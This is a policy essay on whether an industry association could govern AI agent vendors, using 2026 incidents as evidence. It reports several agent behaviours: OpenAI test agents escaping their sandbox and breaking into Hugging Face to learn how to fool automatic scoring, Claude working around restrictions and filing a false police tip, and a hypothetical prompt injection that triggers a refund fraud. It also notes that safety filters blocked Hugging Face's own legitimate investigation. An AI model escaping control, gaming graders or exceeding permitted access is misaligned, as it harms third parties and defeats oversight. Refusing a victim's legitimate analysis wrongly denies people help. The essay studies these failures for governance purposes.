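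Agent vendors also seem less likely to be blamed for each other's accidents. When OpenAI's agents break into another company, people worry about AI in general, and the other leading developers have a reason to care. Few people will hear about a payroll agent that pays the wrong supplier, and the customer will blame whoever sold it. Staufer and colleagues found security incidents or reported concerns for eight of the thirty products, but nobody appears to have measured whether other vendors lost sales as a result. Vendors that rent the same model do share a risk, because a fault in it could affect all their products at once, but that gives them more reason to police their supplier than each other.

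A teenager with some cash could test whether a video game shop followed its code, but a website owner often can't tell that a visitor is an agent. Only seven of the 30 products published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them, and 21 had no documented practice of telling people they were dealing with AI.

The products are also new. Twenty-four of the thirty came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. INPO could return to a plant after two years and find mostly the same equipment, while an association of agent vendors might find a different product.

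The most important difference is probably that vendors can sell AI agents without a licence or membership in a trade association. An American utility can't run a reactor without a federal licence, and it would struggle to insure one without belonging to INPO.

### From the model developer to the deployer

Suppose a hotel chain uses an agent to answer guests' complaints and issue refunds. Four companies might each be responsible for part of it.

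| Role | In this example | What it decides | What it can't easily see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | OpenAI | How the model generally behaves | What the agent can reach inside the hotel's systems |
| Platform | HubSpot | Which safeguards exist, and which are on by default | How OpenAI trained and tested the model |
| Builder | A consultant | The agent's instructions, tools and approval steps | Later changes to the model |
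| Deployer | The hotel chain | Which accounts to connect, and who supervises | How most of the agent works |

Suppose a fraudster hides instructions in a complaint and the agent refunds him $90,000. OpenAI can blame HubSpot for not filtering the message, HubSpot can blame the consultant for turning off the approval step, and the consultant can reply that the hotel chain wanted faster refunds. Staufer and colleagues warn that no single company bears clear responsibility in such an arrangement, and that documents describing only the model may falsely reassure buyers.

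An association could admit all four kinds of company, or it could hold one of them responsible for the whole agent. The card networks did the latter when they fined a shop's bank and let the bank recover the money from the shop. For agents, the platform would be a reasonable choice because it sets the defaults and has a contract with the customer. But platforms currently tend to leave safety to their customers. Seven of the thirteen business platforms in the index described optional safeguards but no way of isolating an agent from other systems. Four of the thirty products, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, had no documented way to stop a running agent.

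### Agents without a vendor

Some agents have no vendor for an association to punish. Seven of the thirty products in the index, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, have a harness whose code anyone can copy and modify. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that attracted a lot of attention and concern in early 2026, runs on people's own computers. Someone who combined an agent like that with an open-weight model could remove the approval steps and delete the logs without dealing with any company. An association could ask websites to stop hosting a dangerous version, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded.

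At the end of 2025 this gap was probably small in ordinary use, since nearly all the indexed products ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini, but it may grow. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that open-source models will soon be about as capable as those that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has a commercial interest in making open models sound dangerous, but the prediction is plausible because open models have usually caught up with the best closed ones fairly quickly.

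Open models can also help the victims of an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in with commercial models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's. The company instead used an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A code that pressed companies to avoid open models would have made that harder.

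Some ordinary vendors will stay out too. The company behind Browser Use advertises that its agent can get past bot-blocking systems and browse "like a human". It has little reason to join an association that would forbid one of its selling points.

### Did AI companies keep earlier promises?

The best-studied AI pledge dates from before agents were common. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report their limitations. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The pledge carried no penalties, and nobody was assigned to check whether companies kept it.

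Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its models to find weaknesses. They looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every question. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

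The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The companies did best on labelling AI-generated images and audio, averaging 92 per cent, but half of them made no such products and mostly got the points automatically. They did worst on protecting their models from theft. The paper gives that average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 in another, apparently because it counts the software company Palantir differently.

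These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guarded its models well but published nothing about it got a zero, even though there can be good reasons not to publish security details. The scoring could also be generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

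Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. The forum may deserve some credit, since it published guidance partly to help members meet such commitments. But all six members had signed in the first round, and they were among the companies with the most money and safety staff. The only other first-round signatory, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, and it had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. The data can't show whether joining the forum made companies more open or more open companies chose to join.

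Wang and colleagues recommend specific commitments that suit each company's role and that the public can check. The 2023 pledge asked companies that mostly didn't develop models to protect their models from theft. A code for agents would make a similar mistake if it gave OpenAI and HubSpot the same duties.

### What agent vendors disclose

Sixteen companies made further safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, but those also mainly concerned models. Agent vendors have made no comparable pledge they can be judged against, so the main evidence is what they choose to publish. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first survey of this kind, found that developers generally wrote plenty about what their agents could do and little about safety. The newer index by Staufer and colleagues covers fewer products in more depth and found much the same pattern.

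Disclosure varied a lot between products. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only one with public information on all eight safety topics, while the products from Moonshot AI and Manus had information on only one. Business platforms lacked public information on 66 per cent of the topics, browser agents on 60 per cent and chat assistants on 44 per cent. So disclosure tended to be lowest among the vendors furthest from developing their own models, most of which the current proposals would leave out. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but fewer than a quarter replied, and only four gave substantive comments.

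The vendors did much better on established standards for data security and privacy. Twenty-five of the thirty products had documented compliance with at least one. Business customers often demand proof of compliance before they buy, so vendors can evidently provide it when a sale depends on it. Customers may still learn little about an agent's behaviour from that proof. HubSpot listed several certificates for Breeze and had hired a firm to try to break into it, but published neither the firm's methods nor its results.

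### What the existing industry bodies can do

Four existing bodies could conceivably enforce a code for agents, though none was set up to do so. None appears ever to have fined or expelled a member over an agent's safety.

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the AI industry has to a safety association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical guidance, but a member that ignored the guidance would risk little more than embarrassment. In 2025 its members also signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses and worrying new abilities in their models. The members are model developers, so HubSpot and most other agent vendors don't belong.

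The Agentic AI Foundation has more influence over how agents work. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that manages shared software projects, launched it in December 2025 to look after several tools that AI companies had donated. One is Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools and data. Twenty of the thirty indexed products support it. The foundation could build safety features into the protocol, such as a standard record of each action. But the protocol is open, so a vendor that left the foundation could keep using it, whereas the card networks could cut a company off from the system it needed.

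The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is mainly a lobby group. It advised NIST that the government should define the safety results it expects from agents without telling companies how to achieve them, and should favour secure products when buying its own. It also warned that overlapping laws could stifle innovation. The advice includes no plan for CCIA to check its members, and if CCIA tried to do so, it would have the same conflict of interest as the American Petroleum Institute.

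The Secure Technology Alliance, whose members work mainly on payments and digital identity, has a forum on AI agents. One of its earlier forums helped American banks and shops coordinate their move to chip cards. The strongest pressure came from the card networks, which announced in 2011 and 2012 that from October 2015 whichever of them, bank or shop, had not upgraded would pay for certain kinds of fraud. The new forum could likewise help companies agree on how an agent should prove that its user approved a payment, and leave the penalties to the card networks.

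### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two series of incidents in 2026 show what any of these bodies would have had to deal with. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, the agents escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers.

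OpenAI had missed an early warning. In late May one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use a message board that agents had improvised. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board or didn't see why it mattered. The agents attacked Hugging Face between about 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible, and by 21 July it had told Hugging Face and the public. It also notified the owners of other services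 on which the agents had used exposed passwords or similar credentials.

OpenAI already had a system that read the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it wasn't running during these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Three researchers spent six days at its offices and took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. Their work corrected part of OpenAI's first account, written on 21 July, which said that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they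 could fool it.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR again admits that its wish to stay on good terms with companies affected some of what it wrote. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the questions it left out, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went and how well OpenAI responded. An association deciding whether to punish OpenAI would have needed answers to those questions.

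### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that Claude had broken into three companies, two of which had not noticed.

Anthropic disclosed more cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

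In one of these cases, in July, the Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm, though a more convincing one could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

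| Incident | Who discovered it? | When did the victim learn whose agent it was? |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Medicare statistics website, June | OpenAI, as far as is publicly known | Almost three months later |
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | About a week after the attack ended |
| Three companies, announced in July | Anthropic, for at least two of them | After Anthropic's review |
| Philadelphia police website, July | Anthropic | About two months later |

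Victims mostly depended on the developer to tell them about the incident. Hugging Face found out much sooner than the Australian government or the Philadelphia police, but it had unusually good security staff and AI tools of its own. Four examples are too few to show how often this happens, especially since the table can't include incidents that nobody discovered.

### What an association would have added

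A code that covered only products on sale would have missed most of this, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face, like Anthropic's agents, were being tested or used internally. OpenAI had also left out many of the safeguards that protect its customers. It later found that ChatGPT's standard setup and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems during the same test. An association would therefore need rules for how members use agents internally, which developers might resist more than rules for finished products.

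A trade association could have helped most by spreading warnings. Anthropic announced its three incidents nine days after OpenAI's public disclosure. If OpenAI had told other developers in late May that its agents were getting onto the internet, those developers could have checked their own tests almost two months earlier. For that to happen, the association would have had to require a report whenever an agent got unauthorised internet access, however harmless it seemed, because OpenAI's own leaders had not yet recognised the danger. INPO collects confidential reports for the same reason. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement might have served this purpose, but it is unclear whether OpenAI used it.

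An association could also have helped Hugging Face identify the attacker. After the announcement on 16 July, the association could have asked all its members to search their records for contact with Hugging Face's servers. That would have saved at most four or five days, and the attack on Hugging Face was already over. But OpenAI's agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, so a faster search might have limited the damage there. The association could also have arranged for Hugging Face to use commercial models without the filters that blocked its investigation, as OpenAI did later.

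Common terms for outside investigations would also help. METR's agreement with Anthropic about the three incidents initially gave METR eight weeks, access to records from outside the period in question, and permission for employees to share confidential information. At OpenAI, METR had six days and a narrower subject. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and ideally to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. An association could require members to do both and let the investigators decide what to examine.

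It would have helped less in discovering the false tip, because if a rule gave members five days to inform a victim, the five days would begin only once the company knew what had happened. To shorten the delay, the association would have to require members to monitor every agent that could reach the internet, including during tests, and check that the monitoring was on.

Punishment is the hardest part to imagine. Expelling OpenAI would have deprived the association of one of its main sources of money and expertise, and OpenAI would have kept its customers. OpenAI, then under intense public scrutiny, had already paused some of its training and put its largest planned run on hold, at what it describes as significant cost, without any association telling it to. A small vendor whose agent did similar damage might never make the news, so an association's penalty could matter much more to it. But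 such a vendor is also less likely to be a member, and SAFA as planned would probably not cover it.
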